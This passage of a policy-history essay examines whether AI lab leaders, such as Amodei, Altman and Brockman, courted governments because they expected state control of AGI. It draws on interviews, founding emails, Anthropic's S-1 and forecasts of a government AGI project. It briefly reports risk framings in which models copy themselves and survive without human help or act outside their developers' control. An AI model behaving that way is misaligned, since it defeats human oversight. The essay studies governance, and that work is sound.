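Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations in 2025 that he and his later co-founders had forecast, while still at OpenAI, that models would keep improving as training costs grew to billions of dollars. He said they had also realised that such models would probably matter a great deal for national security. He was recalling this several years later, to an audience of foreign-policy specialists. Even if his account is accurate, it shows only that he expected AI to affect the power of nations.

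Amodei went much further in an April 2024 interview with Klein, which *KleinAmpdei Transcript Truncated* reproduces. Klein asked whether governments would need to build their own models. Amodei thought some would, but he saw practical obstacles, such as government hiring rules and the difficulty of finding $100 billion for one model. He was more confident that governments should use and fine-tune the companies' models. He then volunteered that, as the head of a private company, he was uncomfortable with how much power the technology might give him. He said private control might be fine for now but felt "a little bit wrong" as a permanent arrangement.

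Klein said he had heard some version of this from the heads of most AI companies, perhaps all, and it reminded him of the prayer to be made chaste, but not yet. He said Amazon, which had just put $2.75 billion into Anthropic, would not want to see its investment nationalized. He knew of no private company that had built something so powerful and then handed it over to the public.

Amodei conceded that Klein was right to be sceptical. Anthropic classifies its models by AI safety level, modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous viruses. A level 4 model could greatly increase the military capabilities of a state such as China or Russia, or would be close to copying itself and surviving without human help. Amodei said that when models reached level 4, it would be time to think about the government's role in "stewarding" the technology, and guessed that this could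 happen anywhere from 2025 to 2028. He suspected that companies could hand over the most dangerous capabilities "without fully turning off the commercial tap". He pointed out that in both world wars, companies had yielded to the state because they understood that there was an emergency.

These remarks by Anthropic's chief executive are the strongest public evidence from any lab leader in the period that labs courted governments because they expected the state to take control of AGI. More than a year before the company's Pentagon contract, he was considering a transfer of some control to the state, had a rough date in mind, and had thought about what the company might keep. This interest in the terms is what we would expect if the bargaining argument is right.

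Amodei's remarks still fall short of forecasting a takeover. He said he did not really know what the government's role would look like, and "stewarding" could mean anything from inspections to ownership. He imagined companies giving up capabilities after someone had demonstrated a danger, rather than officials seizing them. It was Klein who used the word "nationalized." Amodei also did not suggest that a lab would get better terms by befriending officials early, so the interview supports the premises about what leaders expected much better than the premise about how they hoped to benefit.

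In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei was more confident about the power of nations but more cautious about who would control the labs. *Amodei’s AI Plan To Democratize China* summarizes his proposal as an informal coalition of democracies that would work closely with private AI companies to gain a clear lead. The coalition would secure the supply chain, keep advanced chips from its adversaries and use the benefits of AI to persuade other countries not to compete. Governments would set the terms for introducing powerful AI, and the companies would work with them while remaining private.

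Amodei called this strategy an "entente". The physicist Max Tegmark argues in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that it is fundamentally flawed and would harm American national security. A critic in *Current Affairs* considers Amodei's division of the world into good democracies and bad autocracies simplistic, and accuses him of giving a terrible power to the American military. A coalition that works with private companies gives them a reason to seek close ties with governments even if nobody expects the state to take control of AGI.

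In January 2025, Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* for stricter controls on selling chips to China. He predicted that AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. He expected both the United States and China to have it if China could get millions of chips. Otherwise, he thought only the United States and its allies would, and they might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one.

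Amodei thought that even if the United States and China were level in AI, China could direct more talent, money and attention to military uses. He wrote that multiple American companies would have the chips they needed. He therefore seems to have expected several private labs to be at the frontier when superhuman AI arrived, within three years and perhaps within one. This is hard to reconcile with him confidently expecting a single government project, although an essay about export controls was not the obvious place to discuss a takeover of American companies.

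A month later, in an interview with the policy newsletter ChinaTalk, Amodei described ordinary regulation. He said American labs can coordinate in a way that rival countries cannot, because one law can bind all the labs. If they had a two-year lead over China, he said, they might be able to spend six months making their systems safe. He also said that when one lab voluntarily sets a good example, regulators have more reason to go after its less responsible competitors. Amodei evidently saw Anthropic's commitments as a way to put pressure on rivals as well as to keep the state at a distance.

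In January 2026 Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a long essay on the dangers of AI. He imagines a national security adviser reporting that 50 million AI geniuses have suddenly appeared in a data centre, and suggests that a competent adviser might call this the most serious security threat in a century. Yet he complains that many American policymakers deny that AI poses any risk. He can hardly have thought, then, that officials were about to take over the labs because of those risks, although he believed there was a decent chance that much more significant action would eventually be warranted.

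In the essay, Amodei discusses expropriation only of data centres in undemocratic countries that have no frontier labs. He counts AI companies among the actors who might misuse AI to seize power, and wants close scrutiny of how they are run. He writes that their connection to the government is necessary but must have limits. He supports arming democracies with AI in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries, and rules out domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda altogether.

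As The Decoder notes, critics accuse Anthropic of stoking fear to limit competition, and others point to its $200 million Pentagon contract and its partnership with the defense software company Palantir. The company stood to gain from some of Amodei's advice. But he also published limits on what the government may do with AI, which was unlikely to please the government, and within weeks Anthropic had lost its good standing at the Pentagon in a dispute over such limits. If Amodei was courting the state because he expected it to take control, there were limits to what he would accept to win its favor.

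### Other executives

The heads of other companies said less about state control. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has called for an international research centre for AGI modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. If governments built one and it came to lead the field, companies would no longer be doing the frontier work. But Hassabis was recommending international cooperation, which doesn't mean he expected governments to build the centre.

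In an open letter in July 2024, Mark Zuckerberg argued for releasing AI models for anyone to download. He said that the United States could not rely on keeping closed models secret from foreign spies, and that its leading companies should work closely with the government to keep their lead. Open release limits what the state can later control, because officials cannot recall a model that people have already copied. A lab leader might favor it out of fear of nationalization, or because competitors charge for their models.

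Before he moved to Meta in 2025, Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI, which supplied training data to the labs and sold services to the Pentagon. In January 2025 he took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that America must win the "AI war". His claim was about national power, and his company would profit if officials agreed.

Alex Karp, who works outside the frontier labs, made the plainest prediction. He is the chief executive of Palantir, which sells data software to the military and intelligence agencies. In March 2026, Fortune quoted him warning that if Silicon Valley took away everyone's white-collar jobs and also refused to help the military, the result would be "nationalization of our technology". He used a slur for anyone who disagreed. Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, replied "Good point" on social media, according to Wilkins.

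Karp's warning is conditional. He thinks cooperating with the military can help avert nationalization, which would give labs a reason to accommodate the state even if they considered a takeover unlikely otherwise. But he also had reasons of his own to make the argument. He was speaking at a Washington summit on defense and technology hosted by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z, *Palantir CEO Alex Karp on the Zero-Sum AI Race*, 2026). The next month, Palantir published a manifesto, based on his book, claiming that Silicon Valley owes the country "a moral debt". *Palantir published a mini manifesto calling some cultures ‘harmful’ and ‘middling’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes its call for the industry to help with national defense. Karp believes tech companies should work with the military anyway, so he may use the threat of nationalization to persuade people whom the moral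 case has not convinced.

By then the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was also in the news. Neither Karp's warning nor Musk's two-word reply establishes what anyone at a frontier lab expected in 2023 or 2024.

### Prepared statements and unscripted answers

The leaders spoke more frankly about state control when asked about it. In reply to Klein, Altman said he regretted the lack of a public project, and he returned to the idea five years later because people on X were asking about nationalization. Amodei discussed handing over capabilities only after Klein pressed him on what he would do with so much power. In their essays for officials and the wider public, they focused on competition with autocracies and partnership with Washington. When those essays mentioned governments coercing AI companies or seizing data centres, the governments were foreign.

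The lab leaders may have expected state control and kept that expectation out of anything a lawyer or investor might read closely. Or they may not have thought much about it until an interviewer raised it. The interviews fit the second explanation slightly better, because both men gave tentative answers and admitted how little they knew. Amodei had clearly thought a good deal about private power, but he had no worked-out view of what would replace it.

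As in Klein's joke about chastity, an executive who says in an unscripted answer that AGI ought eventually to belong to the public sounds responsible and gives up nothing today. Telling investors that the state might take the company's most valuable technology within four years would have been riskier. Amodei came close to doing that in 2024, on a podcast that executives at Amazon, an Anthropic investor, could hear. This is a reason to take his answer more seriously than Altman's 2021 wish for a public project, which committed OpenAI to nothing.

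## What internal records, court exhibits and securities filings show

An email between founders has a much smaller audience than an interview, and the sender can't know what the company will later need to justify. OpenAI had no commercial product in 2017, and hardly anyone was asking about nationalization.

But someone usually has a reason for making such records public. In a lawsuit, each side picks the emails that embarrass the other. Former employees who talk to reporters have often left on bad terms or joined a competitor. Interviews are also limited by what people remember. *The New Yorker Profiles Sam Altman*, a commentary on a 2026 investigation by the magazine, remarks that Altman seemed unable to remember much when reporters put accusations to him.

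### OpenAI's founding emails

The largest set of internal records comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. Musk co-founded OpenAI and was its main early donor. He left the board in 2018 and sued in 2024, claiming that the others had abandoned OpenAI's original charitable mission. He had lost the case by June 2026, according to *OpenAI confidentially files paperwork for IPO* (Grinstein, 2026).

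Both sides released emails to prove points about profit and about who had wanted to run the company. Because neither was trying to prove anything about governments, the passing remarks on that subject are less likely to have been chosen to favor one side. But both sides may also have left out revealing emails about governments because they had no use for them.

In May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that humanity would almost certainly develop AI and that it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. He asked whether Y Combinator should start "a Manhattan Project for AI". The project would be private, unlike the original, which the US Army ran. A nonprofit would hold the technology for the world, and the researchers would earn start-up-style rewards if they succeeded. The state's role would be regulation, which Altman said the project would obey and actively support.

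An exchange from July 2017 is much closer to a forecast of state control. Musk forwarded a news report on Beijing's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, commenting that the Chinese would do whatever it took to obtain OpenAI's work and that this might be another reason to change course. Greg Brockman, then chief technology officer, agreed and listed the stages he thought OpenAI must go through: a research nonprofit until the end of 2017, a for-profit company from 2018, and finally a "Government project (when: ??)".

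Brockman's email is better evidence that a lab leader expected state control than anything Altman has said in public. Brockman wrote it in private, six years before the period in question, when he had no defense contract to justify. But he left the date blank, so the email can't show that he expected a government project soon enough to affect decisions in 2023. He also described the project as a stage in OpenAI's own plan, not as something the state would impose. He was writing to a donor whose agreement he needed for the for-profit company, and putting a government project at the end of the list may have made the commercial stage sound temporary.

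By September the founders were arguing about who should control AGI. Ilya Sutskever, on behalf of himself and Brockman, told Musk that the structure under discussion could give Musk absolute control over it. Sutskever reminded him that OpenAI existed to prevent an "AGI dictatorship", which Musk feared Demis Hassabis of DeepMind might create. These concerns were about Musk and Hassabis, who both ran companies. If the founders were equally worried about the US government controlling AGI, this would have been a natural place to mention it.

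### The "countries plan"

In *Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?* (*New Yorker*, April 2026), Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz describe an early OpenAI proposal to raise money from rival governments. They investigated Altman for a year and a half, and they base this account on several interviews and on documents from the time.

Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI, hired a former public-interest lawyer named Page Hedley in 2017 to advise on policy and ethics. In an early presentation, Hedley showed executives how OpenAI might help prevent a catastrophic arms race. He suggested that AI labs could form a coalition that would eventually coordinate with an international body resembling NATO. Hedley recalls that Brockman did not see how this would help OpenAI beat its competitors, and kept returning to how the company could raise more money and win.

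Brockman countered that OpenAI could play world powers, including China and Russia, against one another, perhaps by starting a bidding war. Hedley was aghast that OpenAI might sell such a destructive technology to Vladimir Putin. He hoped the executives would drop the idea, but they seem to have grown more excited about it. The idea became known internally as the "countries plan", and the executives discussed it with at least one potential donor.

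Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, described the aim as a prisoner's dilemma in which every nation had to fund OpenAI, because refusing would be "kind of dangerous." A government that refused while its rivals paid would risk seeing them get AGI first. This reverses the dilemma that labs face when they court Washington, because the pressure would have fallen on governments and the money would have gone to OpenAI.

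The executives abandoned the plan later that month, after several employees talked about quitting. Hedley thinks the prospect of losing staff mattered more to Altman than the danger of a war between great powers. If he is right, the prospect of losing staff, which the bargaining argument counts as a drawback of working with governments, was enough to stop the plan.

OpenAI disputes this account. PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan* reports that the company called the characterization "ridiculous" and said people had at most "batted around" high-level ideas about encouraging cooperation between nations. The witnesses also have their own interests. Clark is now head of policy at Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, and Hedley later campaigned against OpenAI's conversion into a more conventional company.

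Before the investigation, Leopold Aschenbrenner had also told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had heard "from multiple people" about a plan by OpenAI's leaders to fund and sell AGI through a bidding war between the United States, China and Russia, as Al-Sibai reported. This gives only modest support, since he was repeating what others had told him, and they may have been the same people who later spoke to the *New Yorker*. The documents are stronger evidence and make it hard to believe that former employees invented the plan, although executives can discuss an idea enthusiastically without coming close to carrying it out.

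If the account is broadly right, it suggests that OpenAI's leaders did not fear an American takeover at the time, or had not thought it through, because trying to auction a decisive technology to Moscow and Beijing would give Washington a strong reason to seize the company. A company might conceivably want several state patrons so that none could control it, but Hedley and Clark both describe a way to raise money. Brockman was also thinking about his own finances that autumn. In a private journal that later became an exhibit in Musk's lawsuit, he asked what would take him to $1 billion.

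The countries plan also differs from the courtship of 2023 to 2025 because it treated the United States as one possible customer among several. In the later period, the labs presented themselves as partners of the United States against China. The records from 2017 therefore can't show that the labs were already carrying out a strategy they completed in 2025.

### Altman's warning about China

Altman reportedly told US officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", and he sought billions of dollars in government funding for OpenAI. According to Kanchwala (2026), in *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government*, intelligence agencies found no evidence of such a programme, and one official called Altman's account a "sales pitch".

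Altman said in 2021 that OpenAI had first sought public funding and found no interest, so the request for money is easy to believe. It is much harder to establish whether he knew that the claim about China was unfounded, and the officials' finding doesn't settle that. The Chinese government published an ambitious national AI plan in July 2017, and Altman may have exaggerated what he had read or heard.

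Altman made what the Copenhagen School calls a securitizing move, presenting AGI as a matter of national security, and officials rejected it. The attempt is hard to reconcile with a fear of expropriation, because officials who believed him might have answered a Chinese Manhattan Project with an American one, and OpenAI could have ended up inside it. Altman apparently either welcomed that possibility or thought the money was worth the risk. Brockman's email of the same year makes the first reading plausible, since it already listed a government project as the last stage.

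Marantz says in WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI* that Altman constantly compares himself to J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. Oppenheimer worked for the state, had little say over how it used the bombs and later lost his security clearance. Given how often he makes the comparison, Altman has probably considered what governments do with such technologies. But the comparison is also flattering, and he may mean only that his work is historic.

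Sam Altman's call to Donald Trump in January 2025 was another private pitch about AGI. The Japan Times describes the call as preparation for an announcement that would outflank Musk, who had a prime place at the inauguration while Altman sat in the overflow room. This suggests that Altman was competing with Musk for the president's favor, which could explain the call even if Altman did not expect the government to take control of AGI.

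### Anthropic's prospectus

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public has to file a registration statement, known as an S-1, that describes its business and its risks. Investors can sue if it leaves out something important, so lawyers have a reason to list every danger they can think of, however remote. A warning in an S-1 is therefore weak evidence that executives expect the event. The absence of a warning may be more informative.

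Anthropic made its S-1 public on 26 October 2026 and amended it the following month. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) counts about 94 pages of risks in a filing of roughly 300. Anthropic tells investors that AI could pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity, that its own models might act outside its control, and that AI could concentrate power within and between countries and destabilize the geopolitical order. A company that discloses these risks would not omit nationalization just because it sounds outlandish.

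Much of what Anthropic says about the government in its prospectus concerns lost business. The company was then fighting the Pentagon in court over its designation as a supply-chain risk. It warns that the dispute could do "significant reputational harm" whatever the outcome, and that customers might delay purchases or demand extra protections in their contracts. The press had reported on the prospectus before its public release, and Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) summarized its warning that government actions and attitudes could cost the company revenue and disrupt its business. These risks come from the state shutting a supplier out, which is nearly the opposite of the state taking over a company because it wants the technology too much.

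*Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic also tells investors its position on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". Such action could include control over releases that amounts to soft nationalization. But the reason Anthropic gives is that officials may dislike its views, while the expectation motive requires Anthropic to expect that officials will want control because AGI matters so much to national security.

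Accounts differ on whether Anthropic's S-1 mentions a government takeover. Nolan puts "possible nationalization" in the heading of her section on political risks. Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, writes that the S-1 may omit the risk that the government tries to seize control of the company. Both could be right if the filing mentions nationalization in general terms without explaining how the government might take over Anthropic. Any warning can't be very prominent, because Porcaro was writing about this risk and was still unsure the filing included it.

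Even a clear warning would prove little. *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) points out that companies, particularly government contractors, routinely caution investors about policy changes. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls such filings mostly repetitious boilerplate, though he thinks some parts matter a great deal. He also finds that Anthropic plays down the danger of its technology and tries to sound as much like a normal company as possible. If he is right, Anthropic may have played down the risk of a government takeover to sound normal, and its near-silence on that risk is less informative than the length of the list suggests.

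The ownership structure is harder to dismiss as boilerplate. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of stock that lets a trust elect most of the board. The trustees are supposed to have expertise in fields including national security and no financial interest in the company. A single share of another class gives a company organized by the founders 50.1 percent of the votes on matters put to stockholders generally. Neither class carries a right to profits.

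These arrangements protect the company's leaders and mission from ordinary shareholders but offer no comparable protection from the state. Porcaro argues that they could even make a seizure cheaper. Founders who saw a government takeover as a serious danger would have had reason to consider this when they designed the shares. They may have done so and concluded that no corporate structure could stop a determined government.

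The filing also comes too late to show much about what Anthropic's leaders foresaw in 2023 or 2024. Any warning in it about state power would only describe what the company had already experienced in its 2026 disputes with the government.

### What OpenAI has told investors

OpenAI's filing would be a useful comparison, because OpenAI was on much better terms with the Pentagon. But CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* reports that the company filed confidentially in June 2026, so the public could not see its list of risks. In a post alongside the announcement, Altman argued that AI should be widely distributed and not controlled by a handful of companies or governments, according to Business Today's *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power* (2026). Just over three months earlier, he had said that AGI might be better as a government project. He may have changed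 his mind, but he was also addressing people who might soon buy shares in a private company.

By 2023, an OpenAI document warned investors in its capped-profit company that they could lose everything and would be wise to think of their investment as a donation. It added that it would be hard to know what role money would play after AGI. The warning was short and did not try to list every risk. Still, OpenAI was considering how AGI might make an investment worthless, and it mentioned the possible end of money but not a government takeover.

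## Forecasts that governments would take over AGI development

In 2017 Greg Brockman listed a government project as OpenAI's last stage and left the date blank. Others later published forecasts that gave a date for such a project. These forecasts help show how reasonable it was to expect state control and when that expectation became common.

### Aschenbrenner's "Project"

The best-known forecast comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner. On 4 June 2024, soon after OpenAI fired him, he released *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay with a chapter on the government's role, *IV. The Project*. He predicted "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028.

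Aschenbrenner expected AI to beat people with doctorates at raw problem-solving by about 2025 or 2026, and to bring large technology companies more than $100 billion a year. By 2027 or 2028, AI agents would be automating software engineering and other office work. Each jump in ability would convince more scientists, executives and officials that AGI was close. At some point a frightening demonstration would occur, perhaps a model that helped a novice make a biological weapon or hacked critical systems on its own. Around 2026 or 2027, officials would start asking whether the country needed a Manhattan Project for AGI. Congress would then appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred leading researchers would move to a secure site.

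Aschenbrenner compared this to the arrival of Covid. In early March 2020 the mayor of New York was still encouraging people to go to Broadway shows, but within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than a tenth of GDP. His other example, the atomic bomb, took longer. Einstein wrote to the president in 1939, Enrico Fermi at first received only $6,000 for his research, and the full-scale effort began in December 1941. These examples show that a government can neglect a danger and then act on an enormous scale. But he chose two cases in which the government acted, and didn't count the warnings that never led to a similar response.

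He thought the project might involve literal nationalization but did not have to. He expected something more like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps a joint venture between the labs, the cloud companies and the government. The labs would merge "voluntarily" (his quotation marks), much as they had made voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023. After the most dangerous period, companies could sell civilian applications, as Boeing had used its work on bombers to build the 707 airliner.

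This would be much milder for a lab's owners than expropriation, because they would keep a business whose terms depended on negotiations with officials. An executive who believed this forecast would have had good reason to build relationships in Washington early.

Aschenbrenner gave several reasons why the state would step in:

- **Espionage.** He thought no private company could protect its models from a determined Chinese effort to steal them. That would take strict vetting, constant monitoring and guarded data centres, with help from the intelligence agencies.
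- **Chain of command.** He thought it unacceptable for a chief executive or a nonprofit board to control something as powerful as a nuclear arsenal. The labs' own governance arrangements, he wrote, had collapsed the first time anyone tested them.
- **Safety.** Competing labs would struggle to slow down together. Someone might have to decide, on ambiguous evidence, whether to delay a training run by three months while China was catching up.
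- **International rivalry.** Only a government could assemble a coalition of democracies and stop hostile states from acquiring superintelligence.

Aschenbrenner described his main claim as a prediction, not a recommendation. But most of his arguments show why the country would need a government project, and governments often fail to do what is needed. His espionage argument supports the prediction best, because proof that China had infiltrated a lab would put every member of Congress under pressure to respond. He thought espionage was fairly likely to be a major part of what triggered the project.

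Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, argued that the essay's dates rested on leaps of faith. He doubted that language models could reason, and that developers would find enough data or stop models from making things up. He also pointed out that Aschenbrenner was raising money for an investment fund based on the same thesis, which is a real conflict of interest. But the objection about reasoning now looks weak. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, noted that by 2025 OpenAI's o3 model was outperforming doctoral-level experts on advanced science questions. Aschenbrenner had predicted roughly this, though it doesn't show that he was right about Congress.

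### Whether people in the industry expected it

Aschenbrenner also reported that he had often raised this forecast with friends in San Francisco over the previous year, and was struck by how surprised most of them were. They had not considered the idea, but once they did, most agreed that it seemed obvious.

He had worked at OpenAI for part of that year, so some of these friends were probably colleagues. If people that close to the labs had not thought about a government project by early 2024, the expectation was probably not widespread when the labs began to court Washington. But a conversation was evidently enough to persuade them, so the idea could have spread quickly after the essay came out.

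Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, a company that studies the national-security risks of AI, write in *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) that people in Silicon Valley had been discussing a Manhattan Project for superintelligence for years. While the Harrises were researching an earlier report, published in March 2024, a researcher took Jeremie aside during a lab tour and urged him to recommend that the government nationalize frontier AI research. They add that others were calling for the same thing almost a year before Aschenbrenner's essay.

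Both accounts could be true. The Harrises interviewed insiders and whistleblowers, many of them worried about security, who were more likely than most to want the state to step in. The researcher on the tour was also asking for nationalization rather than predicting it, and did not run the lab.

Another of the Harrises' sources, a former OpenAI researcher, guessed that OpenAI's leaders neglected security because they thought the government would punish them lightly at most. Tightening security might also have made them lose their lead. He stressed that he had no direct knowledge of their thinking, and the Harrises note that not everyone shared his view. But if he was right, OpenAI's leaders were counting on a lenient government, at least in the near term.

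The Harrises also heard from dozens of people, in government and in the labs, that some companies used their policy teams to filter what officials learned. Some technical researchers wanted to share their concerns with the government, but their employers would not let them. This behaviour looks more like ordinary corporate lobbying than preparation for a takeover, though a lab that hoped to become a trusted partner before one might also want to control what officials heard.

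### Proposals for a national project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, gave the idea its most official endorsement by making an AGI program the first recommendation of its annual report. Its *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024) calls for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. Congress would fund multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The secretary of defense would give AI supplies a "DX" rating, which puts orders for the most important defense programs ahead of a supplier's other work.

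Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who had proposed the idea, told Axios (2025) that the project would have to work through contracts with AI companies. He said the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program had also relied on contracts with companies. Despite its name, the proposal offered the leading labs public money and did not threaten their ownership. A lab that took it seriously had a commercial reason to court officials. A lab outside the project might have had to wait longer for its chips because of the priority rating.

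The recommendation did not bind Congress. None of the first dozen public recommendations in USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) repeats it, although the commission put one recommendation, on advanced technology competition with China, in a classified annex.

Harris and Harris spent a year studying how a national project could succeed and interviewed more than 100 specialists. They thought that if the government launched one, it would recognize the need suddenly. But most of the energy, defense and national-security specialists they consulted, including some inside the government, did not think the government would run the project well day to day. Cost was another obstacle, since analysts expected the largest cloud companies to spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, equal to almost a fifth of the federal discretionary budget. The Harrises therefore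 favored a public-private partnership in which investors would still profit from models that were safe to sell, while the government paid for security and oversight.

The main advocates of a national project thus imagined private companies doing much of the work. If lab leaders expected the same, they expected to become something like defense contractors. That would fit their eagerness to work with the Pentagon better than a fear of expropriation would.

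### An expert workshop

Aschenbrenner called the project inevitable but gave no probability. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* describes a three-hour online workshop held to estimate one. The organizers drew up a list of 82 people and invited 26, of whom 11 took part. Six were professional forecasters, and the other five were experts on US AI policy whose experience included the Pentagon, the CIA and the public-sector divisions of two major AI companies.

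The participants first made estimates on their own, then saw each other's estimates and reasons under pseudonyms. They looked at data on 35 past American innovations, discussed their disagreements and estimated again. This method, the IDEA protocol, does not require consensus.

"AGI" was too vague for this purpose, so the organizers asked about AIR-10, their name for a system that would make leading teams' research on AI algorithms ten times faster. In principle, one could test a system by giving some teams ten weeks without any AI released after 2022 and other teams one week with the system. It would qualify if judges who did not know which teams had used it rated the two groups' work equally good.

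A project counted as government-led only if the government both decided when to start and stop developing the model and acquired the finished product. Participants had to assume that someone would first build AIR-10 in the United States by the end of 2035. On average, they gave a 34 percent chance that a government-led project would be the one to do it. The forecasters averaged 28 percent and the policy experts 40 percent. They divided the total among five routes:

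| Route to a government-led AIR-10 | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| The government coordinates several labs | 14% |
| One lab builds it under a voluntary contract | 9% |
| A government lab builds it from start to finish | 4% |
| A private lab starts, and a government lab takes over and finishes | 4% |
| The government legally compels one lab to build it | 3% |

The organizers called the fourth route nationalization, but they defined it narrowly as the state seizing a company partway through the final project. A company taken over before the project began would count as a government lab. A seizure after the model was finished would not count as a government-led project at all, although two participants thought this more likely than a seizure partway through. So the 4 percent does not estimate the overall chance that a lab's owners would lose their company.

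However, the 34 percent includes contracts that a lab might gladly sign. In the earlier invented example of the bargaining argument, cooperation paid off once the chance of a takeover exceeded 12.5 percent. The workshop's total is well above that, but the nationalization and legal compulsion routes add up to only 7 percent. An executive who agreed with the workshop's estimates would have had to decide whether joining a government consortium amounted to losing control.

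The participants were also very unsure, with 90 percent intervals that ran from 11 to 61 percent on average. The historical rates were generally higher than their estimates. The government had led 78 percent of the megaprojects and 57 percent of the technologies with both civilian and harmful uses, though only 23 percent of past AI developments. Eight of the 11 participants raised their estimates after seeing these figures, but their final answers stayed close to their first ones.

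Those who expected a government-led project mostly cited competition with China. But four participants thought Washington would prefer to support private companies, and four thought AIR-10 might arrive before the government could organize itself. Aschenbrenner drew the opposite conclusion from fast progress, which he thought would frighten officials into acting.

One comment from the workshop comes very close to the expectation motive. Participants suggested that a lab might accept a government contract because it feared coercion later if it refused to cooperate now. They also mentioned funding, legal protection and a chance to influence safety precautions. The organizers kept comments anonymous, so it is unknown whether this one came from someone who had worked at an AI company, but it shows that informed observers found the motive plausible.

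Other forecasts varied widely. The organizers cite a Metaculus forecast of a 13 percent chance that a government project would develop transformative AI. They also cite a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, in which the government works closely with the leading lab by 2027 and controls its key training and deployment decisions.

### Arguments against a government project

Several prominent critics thought a national project would be a bad idea, which is different from thinking it unlikely. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) assumes, as people who want to race do, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. It argues that, on these assumptions, a race would make great-power war, loss of control over the AI, and damage to liberal democracy more likely. War becomes more likely because a state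 that expects to lose everything has reason to act before its rival finishes.

They conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, not a prisoner's dilemma. Each would rather hold back as long as it is confident the other will too, so an agreement could work if both sides could check compliance.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, relies on deterrence. According to Barnett and Scher's summary in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), countries would threaten to sabotage one another's AI projects, which would discourage any of them from racing ahead. A national AGI project would be an obvious target, and everyone the Harrises asked agreed that its energy use would make it impossible to hide.

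Barnett and Scher consider a US national project unacceptably dangerous and want an international agreement to halt frontier development instead. But they think the current light-touch approach cannot last, because governments will become more involved as AI gains military and economic importance. Their forecast is therefore closer to Aschenbrenner's than their opposition to his project suggests.

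The philosopher Nick Bostrom wanted AGI to stay in private hands. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), he proposed that people and governments around the world be allowed to buy shares in the companies building it, under rules set by the host government. He pointed out that an American national project would exclude almost 96 percent of the world's population from ownership. Such a project would also need enormous public funding and could concentrate power in the security services. Companies, by contrast, already operate under well-established property law.

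Bostrom discussed how AGI companies could guard against the risk of expropriation. He wrote that defense contractors had protected themselves by lobbying, hiring former officials and spreading their factories across politically important districts. AGI companies could try the same, but he thought they might be more vulnerable because they could earn enormous profits while employing few people, and voters might blame them for mass unemployment.

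His other suggestions included holding intellectual property through overseas companies, putting data centres in several countries and attracting influential foreign investors. He also considered letting a group of foreign governments switch off American data centres if Washington tried to seize them. A lab that seriously feared a takeover might try some of these measures, but they could make officials suspicious. Lobbying and hiring former officials are less likely to do so, but companies that don't fear expropriation also do both.

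### The forecasts and the position in late 2026

Most of these forecasts appeared too late to explain the labs' first moves. The companies made their voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023, the year before Aschenbrenner's essay. The commission's recommendation came at the end of 2024, and the Gladstone report, Bostrom's paper and the workshop account followed in 2025. They could have influenced that year's Pentagon contracts, but by then the labs also had to consider money and competitors.

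Executives may have reached similar conclusions before anyone published them. Dario Amodei, for example, talked to Ezra Klein about the government "stewarding" the most dangerous models two months before Aschenbrenner's essay came out.

By early December 2026, the United States had no government AGI project, and the leading labs were still private companies. Aschenbrenner's forecast had not failed, because its deadline was 2028, and the workshop's question runs to 2035. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, published in October 2026, still drew on Katzke and Futerman's argument and warned that a race could help turn a crisis over Taiwan into war.

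Washington had become more coercive in the meantime, threatening Anthropic with the Defense Production Act and temporarily restricting one of the company's models. Neither action would count as a government-led project under the workshop's definition, which required the government to both direct a model's development and acquire the result. The workshop had deliberately excluded regulation and oversight, however strong, so its 34 percent figure did not cover the soft nationalization that these measures resemble. A lab leader in 2024 who worried only about a new Manhattan Project would not have been preparing for the kind of state control that emerged over the next two years.

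## The 2023 reporting mandate under the Defense Production Act

In October 2023, President Biden used the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private companies, to make AI developers report to the government. This was seven months before Aschenbrenner proposed a Manhattan Project for AGI in his essay. A lab leader who wondered how the state might take control could now point to a defense law that officials had applied to the industry, although Biden had used one of its mildest powers.

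### What the Act allows

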